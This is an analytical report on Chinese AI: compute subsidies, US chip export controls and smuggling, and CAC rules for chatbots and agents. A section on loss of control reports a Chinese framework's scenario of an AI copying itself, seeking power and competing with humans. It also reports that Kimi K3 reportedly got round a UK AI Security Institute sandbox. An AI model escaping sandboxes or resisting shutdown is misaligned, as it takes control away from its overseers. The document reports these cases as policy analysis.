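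Other places want data centres too. Developers proposed more than 500 in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside western China. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 towns and counties were winning projects away from some major cities.

### What the money has bought

Cheap electricity is probably the clearest benefit. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* reported that data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to a manager at China Mobile's computing centre in the region. At these prices, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would save about 400 million yuan (US$57 million) by being in Inner Mongolia. The region also has a wind and solar project that supplies a computing cluster without using the public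 grid. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, says that China has twice the energy capacity of the United States and that officials plan power stations and data centres together.

Yu considers people China's greatest strength. Half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, including those who work abroad. Universities have given extra places and funding to computing and engineering, and AI is now a compulsory subject in schools. Most of these policies take many years to affect research, so recent subsidies can't have done much to produce today's researchers.

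The crowding that wastes so much money has also benefited the supply chain. Wang compares AI with electric cars, an industry in which about 500 Chinese ventures started between 2015 and 2019 and some 400 later closed. The competition helped survivors such as BYD cut their costs and win customers abroad. Something similar may happen with robots, which use many of the same factories and suppliers. The comparison is less convincing for frontier AI, because a developer needs a lot of advanced chips in one place and can't get them by competing with many similar companies.

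The main sign of waste is idle computing power. Wang reports that many data centres built since the 2023 boom have stood empty or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. RAND also calls the way AI chips reach companies inefficient. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) had already reported a glut of AI data centres with mismatched chips, many of them far from China's technology hubs.

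By March 2026, people and companies in China were using more than 1,000 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) each day as in early 2024. But the available computing power still doesn't match what users need. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The available chips may be the wrong model, in the wrong region or free at the wrong time.

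The central government's answer is a national computing network that would let users draw on spare capacity elsewhere in the country. Official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* show that the network's trial platform could schedule only 110,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, equal to about 7% of China's AI computing capacity of 1.59 million petaflops. The network could help when spare capacity isn't available where or when users need it, but it wouldn't change which chips the data centres have.

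Too many developers have also made similar products. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023. The price war that followed, known as the "Hundred Model War", cut the price of using them through other software by more than 90%. Customers gained much more from this than developers did. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that text models still earn little within China, so laboratories increasingly look for paying users abroad.

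Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the Hundred Model War a serious waste of computing power, and Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. Wang sees few results from Xi's call so far and suggests this is because low prices spread AI through the economy, which is the goal of the AI Plus plan. Officials may have to choose between rapid adoption and healthy profits.

### Does the policy work?

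RAND concluded in a 2025 survey that industrial policy would help Chinese AI companies compete despite the waste, because it adds talent and capital to an already strong private sector. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

The more sceptical study, by DiPippo and colleagues, also comes from RAND. They acknowledge impressive gains in technology and manufacturing but are much more critical of how the state invests. Investigators uncovered corruption at the Big Fund in 2022. Guidance funds typically last six or seven years, but many advanced technologies need 12 to 15. More than half of local funds used contracts that required start-ups that missed a target to buy back the fund's shares, which makes the investment more like a loan. The central government issued stricter rules in January 2026, but DiPippo and colleagues doubt that supervision alone can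 fix problems built into the funds' design.

These two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because a policy can waste a great deal of money and still strengthen an industry. The 2025 survey is about whether state support makes AI companies more competitive, while DiPippo and colleagues cover high-tech industry in general and focus more on the costs. Neither study measures what Chinese AI would have looked like without the support. DeepSeek's history makes it harder to give the state most of the credit, since the company grew out of a hedge fund and the reported investment by state-backed institutions came only after it was famous. The case for the policy is stronger for electricity and training than for the models.

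Analysts also disagree about whether a lack of money is holding Chinese AI back. Wang thinks it isn't, and that foreign governments would have more effect by limiting Chinese companies' access to customers. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group study, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" in the long run than the chip restrictions. Wang is mainly discussing start-ups, which the state is keen to fund, whereas Wright is discussing data centres that cost far more than the guidance funds could cover. Wright's concern seems more relevant to frontier models, particularly if share prices stay low and the big technology companies have to cut spending.

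## How far do chip shortages and export controls hold Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and American export controls are one of the main reasons. The others are a worldwide shortage of memory, smaller budgets, and the Chinese government's reluctance to let in chips that the United States has approved for sale. By most estimates, the United States has many times as much AI computing power as China. It is much harder to estimate how much of this gap the controls caused, or how much the gap slows the development of Chinese models.

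### Where developers feel a shortage

Developers use compute to run experiments, train models and serve users. Experiments are smaller runs that test new designs. In a full training run, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange data, so they need to be fast and well connected. Serving users, also called inference, is easier to split up because a small group of chips can answer a request on its own. But it requires chips continuously, and the number needed grows with the number of customers.

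Weak chips are a bigger problem for training models than for serving them to users, which is less demanding. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. China Telecom has since trained a new model on Ascends, but Chinese laboratories still train on Nvidia chips when they can. To serve its models, DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

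A company with too few chips can protect an important training run by taking chips from other work, so its customers will probably notice the shortage first. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to its server limit after releasing Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions. Experiments probably suffer too, but outsiders rarely hear about the ones a company lacked the chips to run.

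### The American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that American officials could not restrict the Chinese military alone, because Chinese policy is to make the best commercial AI available to it. The controls therefore applied to the whole country.

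The first version of the export controls had serious flaws. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data and underestimated what developers could do with many weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek used it for V3 and R1, the models that made the company famous. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean denser circuits).

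BIS tightened the chip rules that October. In December 2024 it extended them to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. It also added 140 entities to its restricted list and applied the rules to some foreign-made tools, according to Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024).

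The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls. In 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Later that year, after trade talks, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* put the H200 at almost six times as powerful as the H20, and opposed the sales because no Chinese company could make anything as good. Officials have reviewed applications case by case since January 2026. Exporters must show that American buyers won't lose out, and must have the chips tested independently in the United States.

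Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It reversed that advice in November 2026 with a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) attributed to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips a data centre already owns if their use changes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold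 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act alone. The House passed such a bill in January 2026, but the bill has not become law. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote for it.

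### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has been slow to accept the H200 chips that Washington now allows China to buy. In July 2026 it decided to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted companies to use them for training and Chinese chips for inference. This would protect Huawei's sales in inference, where its chips are most competitive.

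The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these must stay outside mainland China. Two people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

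The waiting chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Part of the current shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, which is costly for developers. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (US$900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

### How many chips can China make?

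Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of Huawei's output. It expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap is wider in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022). By that measure, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei. The comparison uses official specifications, so it probably overstates Huawei's relative computing power, because Huawei's software is less mature.

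Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from how much memory Huawei could get. It estimates that 750,000 of the chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. Another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025. About 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and 80,000 use HBM from more recent smuggling. The stockpile should run out this year.

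The figure for Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the weakest part of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is still in early trial production of one advanced type, and Huawei won't disclose who makes the HBM it designs. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips alone would account for half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate.

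Prices also suggest a shortage. Chinese AI chips rose 20% to 50% in price within two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report from September. Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan (about US$37,000) for a 950DT card. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 when it compared Huawei's value for money with Nvidia's, so it probably overstated the value of Huawei's chips. But few Chinese buyers can get Nvidia chips at the official price. At the unofficial mainland price, an H200 costs about three times as much as a 950DT but is only roughly twice as fast, so the Huawei chip may still be the better buy for running models for users.

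SMIC's factories will matter more later in the decade. The controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei tries to compensate by linking far more chips together, and plans systems of 8,192 chips this year. These could work well for some models, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to judge them.

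With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory in 2030, in which Huawei's output was still less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028. These forecasts leave out Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers, but those companies are smaller and compete with Huawei for the same memory.

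Other forecasts also put Huawei far behind American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, under assumptions it described as generous. Feith, an advocate of strict controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much computing power as American companies this year.

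### How much compute does each country have?

Existing chips matter as much as new ones, and estimates of the existing stock vary more. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total. The first added up domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity, and came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, came to 2.8 million.

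The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It starts from a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, mostly for serving users, and assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100-equivalents.

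By October the Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Before the rule on remote access, it expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027. In ChinaTalk's newer model, rentals also make up about a fifth of China's compute, or a third when counting only clusters suitable for training the most advanced models.

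China's industry ministry publishes its own total for computing power, recently 1,882 exaflops. That is thousands of times larger than China's entry in an international ranking of supercomputers, which leaves out most AI data centres. Inc. Russia cited the difference when it described the total as a possible "dark pool". The total would equal roughly 470,000 H100s if the ministry counts the chips' fastest, least precise calculations, and 1.9 million if it counts more precise ones. Neither number exceeds the outside estimates.

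The American total is far larger. Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and OpenAI uses about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

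### Ways round the controls

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought restricted chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China at the time. The range is wide because the evidence comes mainly from indictments and journalism, which cover only discovered cases. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

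In the most prominent prosecution, the US Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Nvidia says it has strict compliance procedures (The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). In 2025, American officials were also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, had helped Chinese firms evade the controls. Megaspeed said it followed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had gone to China.

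After Kimi K3's release, a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Moonshot had not responded by October.

Of the two practices in the accusation, smuggling chips was illegal, while renting them abroad was generally legal before November 2026. It is hard to tell from technical evidence which one took place. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled such chips, but the models don't show which they did.

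### Do the controls preserve an American lead?

The case that export controls hold Chinese developers back is strongest for memory and chipmaking equipment, because we can see how the controls work there. SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines, and its process packs transistors half as densely as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia. Huawei lost its legal supply of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it built one of its two main chips for 2026 around slower memory. A worldwide memory shortage makes this worse, but companies that can legally buy foreign HBM can at least pay the higher price.

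The case is less clear for chip sales. American companies are spending about six times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2026, so the United States would have a large lead in compute even without export controls. But Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy better chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia cards that the rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. That is about a quarter of what Rhodium Group expects all Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure this year.

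The United States' lead in models is also smaller than its lead in compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that the best American models are only about six and a half months ahead. It calculates that the compute gap alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and attributes much of the difference to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

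ChinaTalk expects the remote-access rule to add six months to the American lead if officials enforce it. That seems too high given the Institute for Progress's numbers. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each counts equally, one doubling is worth a little over three months. China would then be delayed by about two months if it lost a third of its best compute. ChinaTalk may be measuring the delay in acquiring compute, which could be longer than the resulting delay in models. Either way, the rule would have less effect if Chinese companies found other chips, and 600,000 H200s are already waiting in Hong Kong.

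### Do they make China more self-reliant, efficient and open?

Critics of the controls say they push China to learn to manage without American technology. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate the domestic market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. But chips sold under a Chinese brand can still contain foreign parts. When investigators took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

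China's leaders wanted self-reliance well before the October 2022 export controls, and Beijing now limits Nvidia imports that Washington allows. The controls probably sped up the existing push for self-reliance. They made Nvidia an unreliable supplier, which gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to do what the government already wanted. As RAND observes, the compute and money that companies use to prepare for future sanctions can't go into better models now.

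Scarcity also encourages efficiency, but Chinese developers are short of capital as well as compute, as Chan told Congress in April 2026. The more efficient models become, the less the controls can restrict their use. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that restricting training chips does little to stop Chinese factories from using AI and collecting data that improves it.

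*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to test the link with openness. It examines activity around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Its main measure is how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, made their own copies ("forks") of projects related to large language models. It compares China with the United States, and also compares language-model projects with other projects, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the explanation.

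After the events, average weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the group the researchers associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls. They also found that China's output of papers on efficient AI, including topics such as shrinking models and running them on phones, grew relative to America's after the 2022 controls.

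The main weakness is that Jin and colleagues identified Chinese developers by time of day, counting every fork before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in Universal Time, which GitHub normally uses, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning on the American east coast. The group also covers three-quarters of the day, so it could show a bigger rise in forks even if developers everywhere increased their forks by the same proportion.

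Other events could also have affected the results. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model would attract Chinese developers even without the controls. The result for research papers is based on numbers of papers rather than shares, and China's total output of AI research was growing quickly. The gap in efficiency papers could therefore have widened without Chinese researchers becoming more interested in efficiency.

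Jin and colleagues also searched American patents and found almost no mention of Chinese models, although researchers at American companies often name them in papers. The team suspects that companies use the models but avoid saying so in legal documents. This may be true, but mentions would also be rare if American companies seldom built products on Chinese models.

Jin and colleagues call their findings associations. The data are consistent with the controls having made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, but they can't show that the controls caused this. They are even weaker evidence about why companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models, because people who use the code create forks after the company has already decided to release it. China's government was also promoting open-source software before the first controls.

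## How do the Party and its regulators limit what developers may release?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC, the internet regulator. The checks mostly concern what the chatbot writes, especially about politics. Since 2024 officials have also paid attention to AI that escapes human control, but much of what they have published on this is still advice. The state controls people and companies more directly, as officials decide whether some AI researchers may travel abroad, and in 2026 they undid an American takeover.

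### Launching a chatbot

The main rules, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must protect data, respect "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing banned content, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also go through an assessment and filing process. In practice, these seem to include almost any public chatbot.

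A developer can carry out the security assessment itself or commission an outside body. It then files the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the CAC's provincial office, according to the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

CAC teams also test how models answer politically sensitive questions. Singer and Sheehan report that these audits focus on whether a model answers appropriately at a high rate. The CAC's first draft of the rules, from April 2023, set a much harder standard. It told companies to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a large language model could have done. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. A technical committee linked to the CAC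 then wrote detailed standards, which were still burdensome but gave developers a clearer idea of how to comply.

Providers have other duties once the service is running. Separate rules on synthetic media require them to check users' real identities, for example by phone or ID card number, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

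By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration. The number of filed services was 64 at the end of 2023, 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, 2026, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*). The CAC therefore accepted more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

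These numbers don't measure how many models or AI companies China has, since one company can file several services. They are also a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analysed more than 6,000 registry records and found that the records track families of models and rarely individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share a single entry. A developer can apparently release a much more capable successor without a new public filing.

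### Business tools, research and open weights

What a company must file depends on who will use the system and who runs the model. According to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, the full filing applies to companies that build their own model, fine-tune someone else's, or run one on their own servers for the public. A company whose app only calls an already filed model needs just the lighter registration, which local offices handle.

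The system generally doesn't cover internal research or tools that only a company's own staff use. A bank could therefore give its employees an AI assistant without filing it, but would have to file or register the same assistant before offering it to customers. Selling access to a model through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, also counts as providing a service.

The rules cover services, and model weights are not a service until someone runs them, so publishing open weights does not appear to require a filing in itself. But a Chinese company that hosts an open-weight model for the public must complete the full filing, even if the original developer has already done so for its own chatbot. Users abroad who download the same model do not have to file. The CAC can check the official chatbot's answers, but it has no similar control over modified copies in other countries.

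### From chatbots to loss of control

Experts working under the CAC's guidance wrote China's first official description of AI escaping human control in a September 2024 safety framework. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with humans for control.

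The revised framework of September 2025 added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence as an earlier step in this scenario. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued a joint policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject rather than as another use of language models. The agencies want developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper actions, and want users to keep the final say over its decisions.

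The policy lists "operational loss of control" among the risks, but this is narrower than the scenario in the safety frameworks. A CAC official mentions it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, according to a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in this sense, although it isn't trying to take power. The newest rules mostly address this kind of failure. Some of the same precautions, such as being able to stop an agent, could also help with the larger danger, but only if the agent doesn't resist them.

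The agent policy also seems less strict than some headlines suggested. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes high-level opinions that prepare for later regulation. These descriptions fit the contents better than CNA's account of what the policy "requires" of developers or City News Service's headline, *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The ministries plan mandatory standards, filing and product recalls for agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and intend to leave low-risk uses to self-regulation.

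In July 2026 the Standardization Administration of China approved a project to write the first of those standards, which will set mandatory safety requirements for agents offered to the public. The drafters are supposed to turn broad principles into requirements that laboratories can test, and regulators could then use the results to decide which products may enter the market. One of the three lead drafters is China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that develops AI itself, so the industry will have a good deal of influence over the tests.

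Under a notice that MIIT explained in November 2026, phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents must pass compatibility checks before they can connect to the network. Companies must also send the ministry a plan before they push an upgraded agent to users' devices, and experts evaluate the results before the full launch. These rules are stricter than the chatbot registry, where new versions mostly go unrecorded. However, they apply to agents that come installed on devices, and the checks focus on matters such as permissions, fraud and data security.

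| Document | Date | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| AI safety frameworks | September 2024, revised September 2025 | No |
| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Yes |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Not directly; it announces binding rules to come |
| Safety standard for agents | Project approved July 2026 | Not yet; mandatory once in force |
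| Notice on devices with built-in agents | Autumn 2026 | Yes |
| Industry pact on agents | November 2026 | No |

Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched the industry pact at a conference in Wuzhen. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, they promised risk assessments, monitoring and emergency cut-offs for agents that behave abnormally. The signatories may well keep these promises, since faulty agents are bad for business, but the pact is voluntary.

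Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. His phrase could refer to either meaning of losing control. The speech is not a law, but officials who want stricter rules can now quote it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems. In August researchers had reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round a sandbox belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute.

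No binding rule in force appears to require developers to test frontier models for this kind of behaviour before release. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed doing so. Regulators rely mainly on developers' own duties, state-backed standards and outside testing.

### Travel, takeovers and chips

Officials have tightened control over AI researchers' travel. In March 2025 they reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because they feared data leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed in their passports around the same time. By May 2026, people in advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if the authorities considered them strategically important,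 according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). That report relies on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people are affected or how often officials refuse permission.

New outbound investment rules followed on 1 July. They restrict sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders in connection with exports that China prohibits, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

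The best-documented case of state control over a company is Manus, a start-up that became famous in 2025 for a general-purpose AI agent. Its founders began in China, then moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore after an American venture capital firm led a funding round. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

Several Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China, and on 27 April the NDRC announced an order to cancel the purchase, which had already closed. A person familiar with the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning against similar deals, because a completed purchase is hard to reverse. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products, according to The Decoder's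 *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

The purchase was reversed anyway. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, as Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reported. In October it raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. Earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. The two founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, so the travel ban had apparently ended. The company is now building a team to make products for China.

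Manus did well out of this in the end, but other founders will probably notice that its move to Singapore gave it little protection, because the Chinese government could reach the company through founders who were still in China. An entrepreneur who hopes to sell to an American buyer now has a reason to leave China earlier and more completely, or not to start there at all.

The state also influences which chips companies buy. Yu describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and guarantee Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand. These measures and Beijing's slow approval of Nvidia's H200 chips put self-reliance ahead of helping developers move quickly.

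### Does political control slow Chinese AI?

Some people argued online in 2023 that censorship would prevent China from having powerful chatbots at all. Developers cannot guarantee that a language model will never discuss a forbidden subject, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and these people believed the Party would not tolerate even occasional slips. They concluded that Chinese companies would have to either keep their models weak or release strong ones that the government would shut down after the first scandal.

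This prediction failed. DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot were among the 346 services on the CAC's list by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, and Kimi K3 ranked among the world's best models when it came out. The argument was right that developers can't fully control what a model writes, but wrong to assume that regulators would insist on full control. Regulators have settled for a high rate of acceptable answers.

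Singer and Sheehan suggest that this tolerance stems partly from a chatbot's limited reach. A forbidden answer about Taiwan goes to one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. That seems plausible, though users can post screenshots.

A more modest claim, that control slows Chinese developers somewhat and adds to their expenses, is much easier to defend. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules. They still have to pay for assessments, filters and staff to deal with regulators. Nobody seems to have measured the total burden, and the growing number of filings doesn't show what companies would have built under lighter rules. China's internet controls also help domestic developers by keeping out foreign competitors such as ChatGPT.

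The content rules probably limit frontier research less than the controls on people and chips do. A developer can add political filters late in development without changing how it trains the underlying model, but it can't as easily replace missing chips or a researcher who left the country because of the travel rules.

### Do officials loosen the rules when growth is at stake?

The events of 2023 are the best evidence that regulators loosen controls when the economy is weak and Chinese companies are behind. Under those conditions, the CAC softened its draft rules within three months. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. But Singer and Sheehan also raise the possibility that the CAC's approvals sped up later because regulators had become confident that companies could control their models' answers.

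Since then, officials have not always loosened the rules when growth was at stake. They introduced the labelling rules in 2025, when the economy was still weak. In 2026 the government restricted travel, cancelled the Manus deal and held back Nvidia imports, even though AI companies were short of both money and chips. A government researcher said in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) that Chinese authorities have produced about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025.

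That number probably exaggerates the tightening, because the same researcher also described guidelines that encourage the use of AI in education, commerce and health. The law firm Bird & Bird's update, *China TMT*, reported much stronger enforcement in late 2025, but its first AI example is that the CAC had accepted 73 more filings, which looks more like ordinary approval than a crackdown.

Officials seem flexible about products but much less so about ownership, staff and foreign technology. They have made it easier to launch a chatbot and plan to leave low-risk AI agents largely alone, which helps spread AI through the economy. But they have accepted significant setbacks for developers where they think national security or self-reliance is involved.

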